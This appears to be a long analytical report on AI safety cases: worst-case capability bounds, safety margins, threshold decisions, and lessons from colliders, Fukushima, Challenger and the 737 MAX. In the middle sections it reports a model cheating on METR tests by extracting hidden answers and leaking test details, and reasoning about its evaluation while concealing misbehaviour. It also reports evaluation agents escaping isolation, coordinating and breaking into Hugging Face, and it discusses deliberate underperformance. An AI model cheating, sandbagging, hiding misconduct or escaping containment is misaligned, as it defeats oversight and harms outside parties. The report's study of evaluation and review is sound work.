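Hong and colleagues designed a superiority trial, which starts by assuming that AI makes no difference and looks for evidence that it does. A small or careless trial of this kind tends to find nothing, which favors a developer who hopes to show that a model is safe. To support a worst-case bound, researchers would instead have to first state the largest effect they could tolerate, such as a doubling, and then assume that the effect is at least that large unless the whole interval estimate falls below it. A trial with too little data would then fail to show that the model is safe. Medical researchers do something similar in non-inferiority trials,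 which test whether a new treatment is unacceptably worse than the standard one.

This design needs many more people. If AI made no difference and 6% of each group completed the sequence, researchers would need nearly 700 people per group for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling at the same 95% level. If AI raised success by a factor of 1.4, they would need about 2,200 per group, because the true effect would be closer to the limit. With an easier task that a quarter of the internet group could complete, about 130 people per group would be enough if AI made no difference. But results on an easier task are weaker evidence about the whole sequence. The task also can't be so easy that doubling the success rate is impossible, as it was for cell culture, where more than half of the internet group succeeded.

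Even a larger trial would have bounded only how much these models helped these novices. The novices used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so blocked answers do not explain the result. But participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. However, participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to build.

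### Setting the margin

A developer that finds a model below a threshold also needs to know how far below. Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring this by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that also fails the easier versions has a wider margin than one that fails only the last step of the full task.

Suppose a model would become dangerous once it could do tasks that take a skilled person 80 hours, and testers find that it can do 10-hour tasks. The threshold is eight times higher, or three doublings away, and the developer might allocate those doublings as follows.

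| Purpose | Share of the margin | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | One doubling | The test's confidence interval extends to 20 hours |
| Better tools or retraining after the test | One doubling | Past gains, plus a guess about the next one |
| Newer models before the next full test | One doubling | The recent trend |

If the abilities of new models double every four months, the last doubling before the danger threshold takes four months. If progress becomes twice as fast, it takes two. If the developer needs a month to test the model and strengthen safeguards, the next test must begin after one month instead of three to allow for the faster progress.

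The allowance for measurement error has the firmest basis, because testers can calculate it. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% chance of completing tasks of 162 minutes. The interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, so the upper end was 2.2 times the estimate, slightly more than one doubling.

Nobody can calculate how large the allowance for better tools should be, so it is partly a judgement. The next gain could be larger than any so far. Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to cover improvements that other people keep secret. They also mention that governments may have private collections of software flaws that they could use to train a model.

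Developers can use the past trend for the retest interval, but they again have to judge how much faster progress might become. The 80-hour limit in the example is the least certain number because nobody has observed the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Goemans and colleagues chose a threshold in words because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical one.

A margin can also cover later models. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further small improvements were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models that copy themselves and evade control. It later judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be such an improvement because its result was on trend and OpenAI had made no risky changes to its design, training incentives or access to tools. These conditions matter because a new training method could eliminate the margin in a single release.

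### When rule-out tests are used up

Once a model passes a rule-out test, its developer can no longer use that test to argue that the model is safe. The developer then needs a harder test, and the harder the test, the smaller the margin between the capability it measures and the dangerous capability.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its standard set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another, it submitted code that revealed information about the hidden tests. The measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

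| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the usual rule puts Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

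The usual rule, which counts a cheating attempt as a failure, is the least suitable of the three for a worst-case bound. It can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Counting the attempt as a success can overstate the ability to do honest work, though breaking into a test is a skill that matters for cyberattacks. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. If the danger threshold were 100 hours, the usual rule would put the whole interval below it, while the other two would not rule out a dangerous model.

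METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It therefore judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach Critical, OpenAI's highest risk level, for AI self-improvement. The judgement is reasonable, but a trend describes typical progress, and a worst-case bound has to cover a model that departs from the trend.

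Cheating also affects how to interpret failures. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues described deliberate underperformance by a model as hypothetical. METR did not report that Sol had deliberately underperformed, but it saw the model reason about the evaluation environment and learned of attempts to conceal misbehaviour. These findings make it harder to assume that a model was trying when it failed a test.

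The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are fully saturated, meaning they have become too easy to show differences between models, and that the company relies on "vibes" instead.

### "Cannot rule out" and "not yet"

When tests can no longer show whether a model is below a danger threshold, its developer can treat it as dangerous until better evidence is available. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets from a general instruction. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that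 did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor the model's actions during training and testing. OpenAI also told Axios that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

The next weeks of testing confirmed the suspicion. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

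Taking precautions before the evidence is complete makes sense when missing a danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. If it would do 50 times as much harm as unnecessary precautions, the precautions are worthwhile whenever the probability of danger exceeds 2%. They are therefore worthwhile even for a developer who is 95% confident that the model is below the threshold. Astra turned out to need the precautions, but we can't tell from one case how often such warnings are correct.

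The classification also meant that OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was unable to do the harm, so its case for release had to rely on safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Filters and monitoring have to catch the rest. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release.

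Anthropic, by contrast, continued to argue that its model lacked the capabilities that define its highest threshold in biology and chemistry. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1, which concerns help with making known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company had already placed below CB-2. Opus 5.5 also shared several of the weaknesses behind that earlier decision, and these limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already used for other models.

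These shared weaknesses are the strongest part of the argument because they point to a step that the model cannot do. The comparison is weaker, since any mistake about Mythos 5.1 carries over to Opus 5.5. Small differences can also add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned in the gpt-oss study. If five successors are each 10% more capable than the model before, the fifth is 61% more capable than the original.

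The two companies' conclusions need different evidence. "Not CB-2" is an upper bound and needs the whole inability argument, while "cannot rule out" requires only serious doubt. The subject also affects what can be tested. OpenAI could watch Astra break into a real browser in a controlled setting, but nobody can safely let a model help build a new biological weapon. Anthropic itself had taken the precautionary approach in 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached an earlier threshold for help with weapons. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, it applied the stronger safeguards.

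The threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from a policy-tracking website, describes a new definition of CB-2. The old definition concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. To meet the new one, a model must be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new definition looks harder to meet. Two models described as "below CB-2" may therefore have been judged against different thresholds.

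### The safety engineers' objections

Feakins, Habli and Morgan also object to how developers construct AI safety cases. In the cyber template, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence about monitoring and emergency plans. They point out that the template gives no argument for why this evidence supports the claim. They are right, because a plan to respond to new attacks does not show that none will occur. The developer could more defensibly claim that it can detect and stop such attacks before they do serious harm, and it could test this claim in exercises.

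They also want developers to reduce dangers throughout a model's life. For chemical and biological weapons, this starts with the hazardous material in the training data, continues with training the model to refuse, and ends with a named person accepting the remaining risk. They worry about "paper safety", in which a safety case merely approves a decision the developer has already made. An inability argument is vulnerable to this if the developer writes it only after building the model, when a bad result would delay the release.

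The earlier papers already address some of this. Goemans and colleagues present their template as a proof of concept that does not guarantee safety, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) does not claim that its sketch of an inability argument would be sufficient or sound. Clymer and colleagues say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training. Goemans and colleagues also doubt that methods from other industries transfer easily to AI. Engineers can often predict how a part will behave from its design, but nobody can yet reliably predict a language model's capabilities from its training.

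That difference is a good reason to keep testing finished models, but not to leave the earlier decisions out of the safety case. For example, if a developer has removed hazardous material from the training data, a low score on a biology test is easier to believe because there is a known reason for it. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods will be hard to apply to systems as uncertain as these. Their example shows how to organise the evidence on weapons and deceptive models, but it does not solve the problem of strategies that nobody has listed.

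## Reviewing a bound and deciding when it has expired

A bound can be wrong from the start because its argument contains a mistake, or become wrong later as evidence accumulates and the system changes. A reviewer has to judge how likely the argument is to be flawed, check whether anyone has acted on new evidence, look for warnings that the organisation has learned to tolerate, and decide when the bound expires. Some of the most demanding reviews concern particle colliders, whose builders had to show that their experiments would not destroy the Earth.

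### Allowing for a flawed argument

A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion has calculated it on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

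The report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose this is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. The total is then

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about a thousand times the report's figure. A smaller figure in the report would hardly change this. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same allowances for error, the answer would still be one in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw, on the other hand, would halve the total.

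To estimate that chance, Ord and colleagues start with retractions. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower limit on the rate of serious errors, though they accept that physics may be more reliable than medicine.

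A reviewer can be more specific by examining the argument's theory, model and calculations separately. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model ignored the contribution of lithium-7, so they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons when the actual yield was 15. Calculations can also be wrong, even when people know the stakes are high. Hospital studies suggest that 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose, although staff know a mistake could kill. Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable estimate of the chance of error per simple calculation in risk assessments.

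Allowing for a flaw in the argument raises the average risk, even though the flaw could mean that the true risk is lower than reported, because a figure of 10⁻⁹ can rise far more than it can fall. The probability of catastrophe if the argument fails is the hardest term to estimate, but even a rough value is enough to show when the reported figure no longer matters.

### The cosmic-ray argument for Brookhaven's collider

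In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which ordinary atoms lack. A long-lived strangelet with a negative charge could attract nuclei and convert them into strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that strangelets that decay quickly or have a positive charge would be harmless.

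*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, gave theoretical reasons why a dangerous strangelet was very unlikely. It also argued that similar collisions had already occurred in nature without causing a disaster.

1. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei. Over 5 billion years, about 10²⁸ of their iron nuclei have hit iron on the Moon with at least the energy of earlier heavy-ion experiments.
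2. The Moon still exists, so none of these collisions produced a dangerous strangelet that came to rest there.
3. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years, so its chance of producing one must be small.

The last step depends on how similar cosmic-ray collisions with the Moon are to collisions at RHIC. Gold is heavier than iron and much rarer in cosmic rays. A strangelet from a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up in the lunar soil, while one from a head-on collision at RHIC could be nearly at rest. The bound for ten years of operation ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, depending on the assumptions about these differences.

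The physicists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Some of these collisions would leave slow strangelets, which new stars would absorb. A dangerous strangelet would make its star explode, so the observed number of supernovae limits how often this happens. Their main bound on the risk was 2 × 10⁻⁸ for ten years at RHIC. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far above that bound.

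### Kent's criticism of the accepted bound

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) argues that even a valid bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ was not small enough. With six billion people then alive, that bound allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest bound from the Moon allows 60,000. Kent doubts that RHIC would have received permission if it were certain to kill 120 people. He stresses that these are upper limits, and that the true risk is zero if current theory is right.

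Some of the reassurances also misread the bounds. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year periods. If the risk equalled their bound, the expected number of catastrophes over that time would be one, and the chance of at least one would be 63%. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that bounds as weak as 10⁻⁴ left "a comfortable margin of error".

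The Moon's survival is also weaker evidence than the bounds imply. Kent points out that the bounds correspond to a risk at which we would expect one such disaster on the Moon so far. At that risk, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. By the zero-failure rule, 95% confidence bounds would be three times as high.

After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions and wrote that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. They maintained that the theoretical arguments were sufficient without the bounds. According to Kent, Brookhaven had obtained permission for the experiment partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no effort to obtain it again. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected text.

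Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable risk before anyone calculates the bound. He uses British radiation rules as a comparison, which aim to keep the risk of an event that might kill about five people below one in a million per year. Treating each life equally gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year for an event that would kill everyone. Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, considered a less strict test, under which a collider is acceptable if it is less dangerous than asteroids. Kent replies that an unavoidable risk does not justify adding an avoidable one. Reviewers can still disagree about the limit, but a reviewer who sets none in advance can call almost any result small.

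Another problem went unnoticed until RHIC had been running for about five years. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, because every living observer would be on a surviving planet even if most planets had been destroyed. They proposed a correction based on the Earth's age, arguing that if disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier than ours. They concluded that the annual risk from colliders was below 10⁻¹².

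Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction was itself wrong. If disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that forms late is as likely to survive for a given time as one that forms early, so the date of formation is no evidence about the rate. The objection has less force for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, because the decay would also prevent later planets from forming. Tegmark and Bostrom needed their correction mainly for that case. But Kent also found that the step from natural disasters to colliders used a factor of 1,000, where cautious assumptions support only a factor of 10. Using the smaller factor would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰, even without the first objection.

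### When a second argument helps

If two arguments for safety each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. With the figures used earlier, the risk falls from about 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁹. If one flaw in ten affects both arguments, the risk falls only to about 10⁻⁷, and shared flaws account for most of what remains, as common causes do for a reactor's safeguards.

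Before CERN started the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008, safety reviews used several arguments in sequence. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) estimated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth. Particles produced by cosmic-ray collisions move much faster than those produced in a collider, so this comparison could not exclude every danger from microscopic black holes. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) therefore examined what would happen if each reason for safety failed.

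1. Quantum theory implies that microscopic black holes would evaporate almost immediately.
2. If they did not evaporate, many would start with an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped any charged black holes that cosmic rays produced, and both still exist.
3. If the black holes also lost their charge, they could pass through the Earth. The danger would then depend on the distance at which gravity changes from a stronger, extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one. If this distance is below about 200 angstroms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole could not grow significantly in the Earth within the Sun's lifetime. If it is above about 15 angstroms, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, dense dead stars that have survived for a billion years or more.

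The two ranges in the last step overlap, so every distance falls under at least one argument. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, which makes both limits cautious.

The first two arguments depend on similar quantum principles, which helps here. The black holes would be dangerous only if they lost their charge but did not evaporate. If one mistake in the theory ruled out both processes, they would stay charged and the second argument would apply. But Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, note that something peculiar to a black hole's horizon might prevent evaporation without preventing the loss of charge, so the evidence from stars is still necessary.

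Kent notes that the theoretical arguments about strangelets and the bounds from observation are not independent, because the bounds also use theory to predict how strangelets move and decay. The bound from the Moon fails if only gold collisions at RHIC's energy or above create strangelets and those collisions leave them at rest. The bound from supernovae fails if strangelets last long enough to do damage at RHIC but decay before they reach a star. Using both bounds helps because a dangerous strangelet would have to fall outside both. Jaffe and colleagues object that nobody can establish a limit if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. They add that none of these assumptions makes a dangerous strangelet more likely.

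Measurements can sometimes replace a disputed assumption. By 2008, RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are similar in size to iron, and the results supported the comparison between iron and gold. The speeds of the particles produced at RHIC also supported the earlier assumption about strangelets. Ellis and colleagues planned to test their model with the first thousand or so heavy-ion collisions at the LHC. Such a test is better than another calculation based on the same theory, and it checks the assumption when the machine has done very little of its planned work.

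Ord and colleagues considered the layered argument for the LHC much stronger than a single one, but still insufficient. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the whole case has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the safety report contains no argument for any such limit, and a reviewer should note that gap.

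Looking for shared flaws is a separate task. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent wants a devil's advocate to search for ways the safety argument could fail. He did this himself for positively charged strangelets, which other physicists regarded as harmless. He thought they might be dangerous if something carried them into the Sun, although the risk appeared small.

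### Whether anyone acted on new evidence

The operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant calculated that a tsunami could far exceed the design basis, but did not strengthen the plant's protection in time. The table shows how the estimates changed, in metres above the plant's reference sea level. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was at 10 metres.

| Year | Basis | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Waves from the 1960 Chilean earthquake, measured at a nearby port | 3.1 m |
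| 2002 | A method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | Internal trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima | 15.7 m |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The tsunami that struck on 11 March | About 14 to 15 m |

The 2002 method relied mainly on historical earthquakes, and none on record had produced a large tsunami from the part of the trench directly off Fukushima. That year, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that such an earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench. It estimated the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% for any particular stretch.

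In 2008, TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, took a model of an 1896 earthquake that had struck further north, moved it to the sea off Fukushima, and calculated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. Its managers doubted that the assumption was realistic and asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study it. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later, the tsunami flooded the plant and cut off the power for cooling, and three reactor cores melted.

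*The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency, found that TEPCO had taken no additional protective measures while the study continued. In 2012, Japan's parliamentary commission called the accident man-made and found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power.

TEPCO had some reason to doubt the new estimate, because experts disagreed about the earthquake. The estimate of 15.7 metres was also close to the actual height partly by luck, since the 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one in the calculation. But this doubt did not make the old estimate safe to rely on. The Headquarters' figure of 6% in 30 years is about one in 500 per year. If a reviewer in 2008 had given the Headquarters only a 10% chance of being right, and each such earthquake flooded the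 plant, this source alone would have added a flooding risk of one in 5,000 per year. That is twice the limit of one in 10,000 that the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers recommended for severe core damage at existing plants.

Waiting for better evidence can be reasonable if someone reduces the risk in the meantime. TEPCO could have made rooms watertight or placed backup power on higher ground before the experts agreed on a tsunami height. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived the flood, and operators used it to keep reactors 5 and 6 cool. A reviewer should ask for every internal estimate that exceeds the bound, including trial calculations, and find out who saw it, when they saw it, and what protection they added while they investigated.

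### Tolerated warnings

An organisation can also weaken a bound gradually without deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and called this process the normalisation of deviance. People observe something their safety rules do not allow, no disaster follows, and after several repetitions they treat it as normal. Careful, honest people can do this too. At NASA, competent engineers and managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

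Each safe landing with eroded booster seals made it easier for NASA to approve the next launch. Schedule pressure added to this, and eventually engineers who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it was unsafe, although managers should have had to prove it was safe. The flight record could not justify this change, because the Shuttle had flown only 24 times without a loss before the Challenger accident. By the zero-failure rule, that excludes only risks above about 12% per flight.

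Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies. They describe four causes:

- Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle.
- People treat past success as proof of safety.
- The division of work keeps warnings from reaching those who could act on them.
- Outside oversight becomes less independent over time.

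At Three Mile Island, for example, operators had become used to handling minor faults informally, so nobody analysed them systematically. Barkett and colleagues argue that all four causes are present at the leading AI developers. When a model passes its tests and enters service without a catastrophe, it becomes harder to demand stricter standards for the next model, even if it is more capable.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Barkett and colleagues chose three well-documented disasters, which can show how normalisation works but not how often organisations tolerate warnings without having an accident. They acknowledge that resignations by safety researchers and changes to company policies could also be signs that organisations are learning. AI developers also discuss these risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

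Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to tell whether a company is learning or normalising deviance. If it is learning, its policies should change when new safety information arrives, whereas if it is normalising deviance, they should become more permissive after competitors act. A reviewer could apply this test to a series of revisions, such as changes in the definitions of capability thresholds. A single revision would be weak evidence, because new safety information and a competitor's release can arrive in the same month.

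Reviewers can look for the same pattern in the record of anomalies. For each anomaly, they should check what the safety case predicted, what happened, and whether the developer fixed the cause or changed the definition of acceptable behaviour. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of its tests and the developer promises to investigate. The next model cheats on 3%, and the developer describes this as a known limitation. Reviewers can ask whether the original reviewers would have accepted 3% if someone had proposed it in advance. Barkett and colleagues recommend that organisations answer safety objections in writing and send them to someone outside the chain of command that wants to release the product.

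### The Hugging Face incident as a precursor

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report, which describes how the agents combined several exploits to compromise Hugging Face's working systems. METR investigated in August 2026 and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

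The evaluation assumed that agents inside the test could not affect anything outside it. The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another, but both forms of isolation failed. This was a real accident for Hugging Face and also a precursor to worse ones. A reviewer would treat the escape as certain, as analysts do with reactor precursors, and ask what else would have kept these agents from causing more serious harm.

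Several kinds of claim need revision after such an event. A claim that a model cannot harm outsiders before its release has to count testing as exposure, because the harm occurred during a test. Any claim that such agents could not escape from a similar environment is false. If the agents share what they learn, 1,200 runs are not 1,200 independent trials, and a bound that assumes they are is too low. Developers that use similar test environments should check their own claims, even if their agents have never escaped.

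Other parts of OpenAI's safety cases may still be valid despite the incident. For example, a result about biology may hold if the agents in that test could not communicate or tamper with the scores. To decide quickly which results still hold, reviewers need a list of the claims that depend on each assumption. Without one, they have to either repeat every test or assume that few claims are affected.

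### Setting expiry conditions

Before anyone has a reason to keep a bound, reviewers should write down the conditions under which it expires. Six conditions cover most cases for an AI model.

| Condition | What may have changed | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | Abilities, refusals and behaviour under test | Capability tests and safeguards |
| New tool or wider access | The systems the model can reach | The list of hazards, then tests with the tool |
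| New user group | Skills, motives and typical queries | The assumed adversary and the failure rate |
| New elicitation method | The highest score that testers can obtain | Claims with the smallest margin |
| Near miss | Belief in an assumption or safeguard | Every claim that depends on it |
| Fixed date | Anything that nobody noticed | The whole case |

Each condition needs a measurable limit. Suppose a developer's bound includes an allowance for better elicitation to double the length of the tasks a model can complete. A new method that increases this length by half uses more than half of the allowance, because two such improvements would multiply the length by 2.25. The developer could agree in advance to repeat its tests after an improvement of that size. If the limit is too sensitive, minor alarms may become so frequent that reviewers start approving changes without examining them, which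 is another form of normalised deviance.

Part of a bound can expire while the rest remains valid. Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the black-hole analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy of the LHC. They could still exclude charged black holes, and black holes in theories with more than six dimensions would still grow too slowly to matter. But the evidence from white dwarfs no longer covered every case of neutral black holes in six dimensions, which left "some loophole". In those cases, a black hole would still need at least hundreds of thousands of years to consume the Earth. Sokolov and Pshirkov suggested that better data on cosmic rays or new astronomical observations could close the loophole.

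The new study also found that Giddings and Mangano had simplified their earlier calculation by assuming that all the black holes from a collider would have the minimum mass. Under this assumption, the calculation for the larger machine would include only 50 to 70% of the black holes that the Earth would trap. The error is too small to matter for most purposes, but it remained in the published analysis for eight years, until a new machine prompted the review that found it.

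The expiry date should leave enough time for a new assessment before the margin is likely to run out. A date is useful even if none of the other conditions occurs, because attackers may find a new method without publishing it and users may change their habits slowly. When the date passes, the old approval should end automatically. If it continues until someone proves that the system is dangerous, the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA.

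The reviewers also need to specify what happens after a bound expires. A developer might withdraw the new tool, limit access to known users or return to the previous model until the review is complete. These measures should be prepared in advance, since people under pressure may otherwise spend the waiting period arguing about them. The developer should also mark the old safety report as superseded. Otherwise people may rely on it, as readers of Brookhaven's website could in 2003.

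### A reviewer's checklist

1. Write down the acceptable risk before looking at the calculated bound.
2. Estimate the chance that the theory, model or calculations are wrong, and the risk if they are.
3. For each supporting argument, identify the assumptions it shares with the others.
4. Have someone repeat the calculations, and ask someone else to look for a path to harm that the argument omits.
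5. Request every estimate that exceeds the bound, and check what protection its owners added while they investigated.
6. Compare recorded anomalies with the original rules, and look for rules that changed after the anomaly.
7. After a near miss, review every claim that used the failed assumption.
8. Set measurable expiry conditions, a date, and the restrictions that apply when the bound lapses.

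## When the developer certifies its own bound

Self-certification means that the organisation that makes a product, or people it pays and directs, approve a safety claim about that product. It is common because the maker usually knows the product best and using an outside assessor takes time and money. It is also common for claims about events that have never happened, where bias is hardest to notice.

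### Why a biased bound goes uncorrected

An engineer who understates the chance of a rare disaster may never find out, unlike a weather forecaster who understates the chance of rain and finds out within weeks. Suppose the true risk is one in 1,000 per year, and the calculation depends on five uncertain assumptions. If the engineer picks a value for each that is too favourable by a factor of two, the calculated risk is 32 times too low, or one in 32,000. Ten years without a disaster would have a 99.0% chance at the true risk and a 99.97% chance at the calculated one, so the record cannot show which is right.

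The assumptions therefore determine the result, and a developer can choose them badly without meaning to deceive anyone. Several values are often defensible for the same assumption. A team that wants to release a product will tend to check an alarming value more closely than a reassuring one, and stop looking for mistakes once the answer is acceptable. Each choice can pass review even when together they make the bound far too optimistic.

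Fear of an accident gives some protection, because a disaster would also hurt the company. But a delay is certain to hurt the present managers, while a disaster is unlikely and may happen after they have left.

### The case for self-assessment

Developers have advantages as assessors because they know which shortcuts the designers took, which tests failed and which results were unexpected. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, studied the pace of research at Anthropic in 2026, it thought the two people who knew most about measuring that pace were Anthropic employees. METR's view of what might slow the research changed several times as it received more detailed information.

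Insiders can also act faster. METR's assessment lasted 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training two unreleased models between August and October, roughly the same period. So an outside review of every internal model could be out of date before the reviewers finished writing it.

Confidentiality is a further reason to keep an assessment inside the company. Details of a dangerous ability can help attackers, and details of a training method can help competitors. Sharing them with an outside assessor also gives thieves another place to steal them from. METR's *Updates* page reports that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

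These are good reasons for developers to produce most of the evidence, but weaker reasons for developers to decide whether it is sufficient. That judgement depends less on detailed knowledge and more on how much doubt the assessor will tolerate.

### How Boeing certified the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators tried to get the benefits of self-assessment while keeping the final decision. The FAA has long allowed some manufacturers' employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit for this purpose, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. Boeing paid the unit's members and managed their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

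Two Boeing 737 MAX planes then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a false reading from one sensor activated MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The pilots pulled the nose up, but MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

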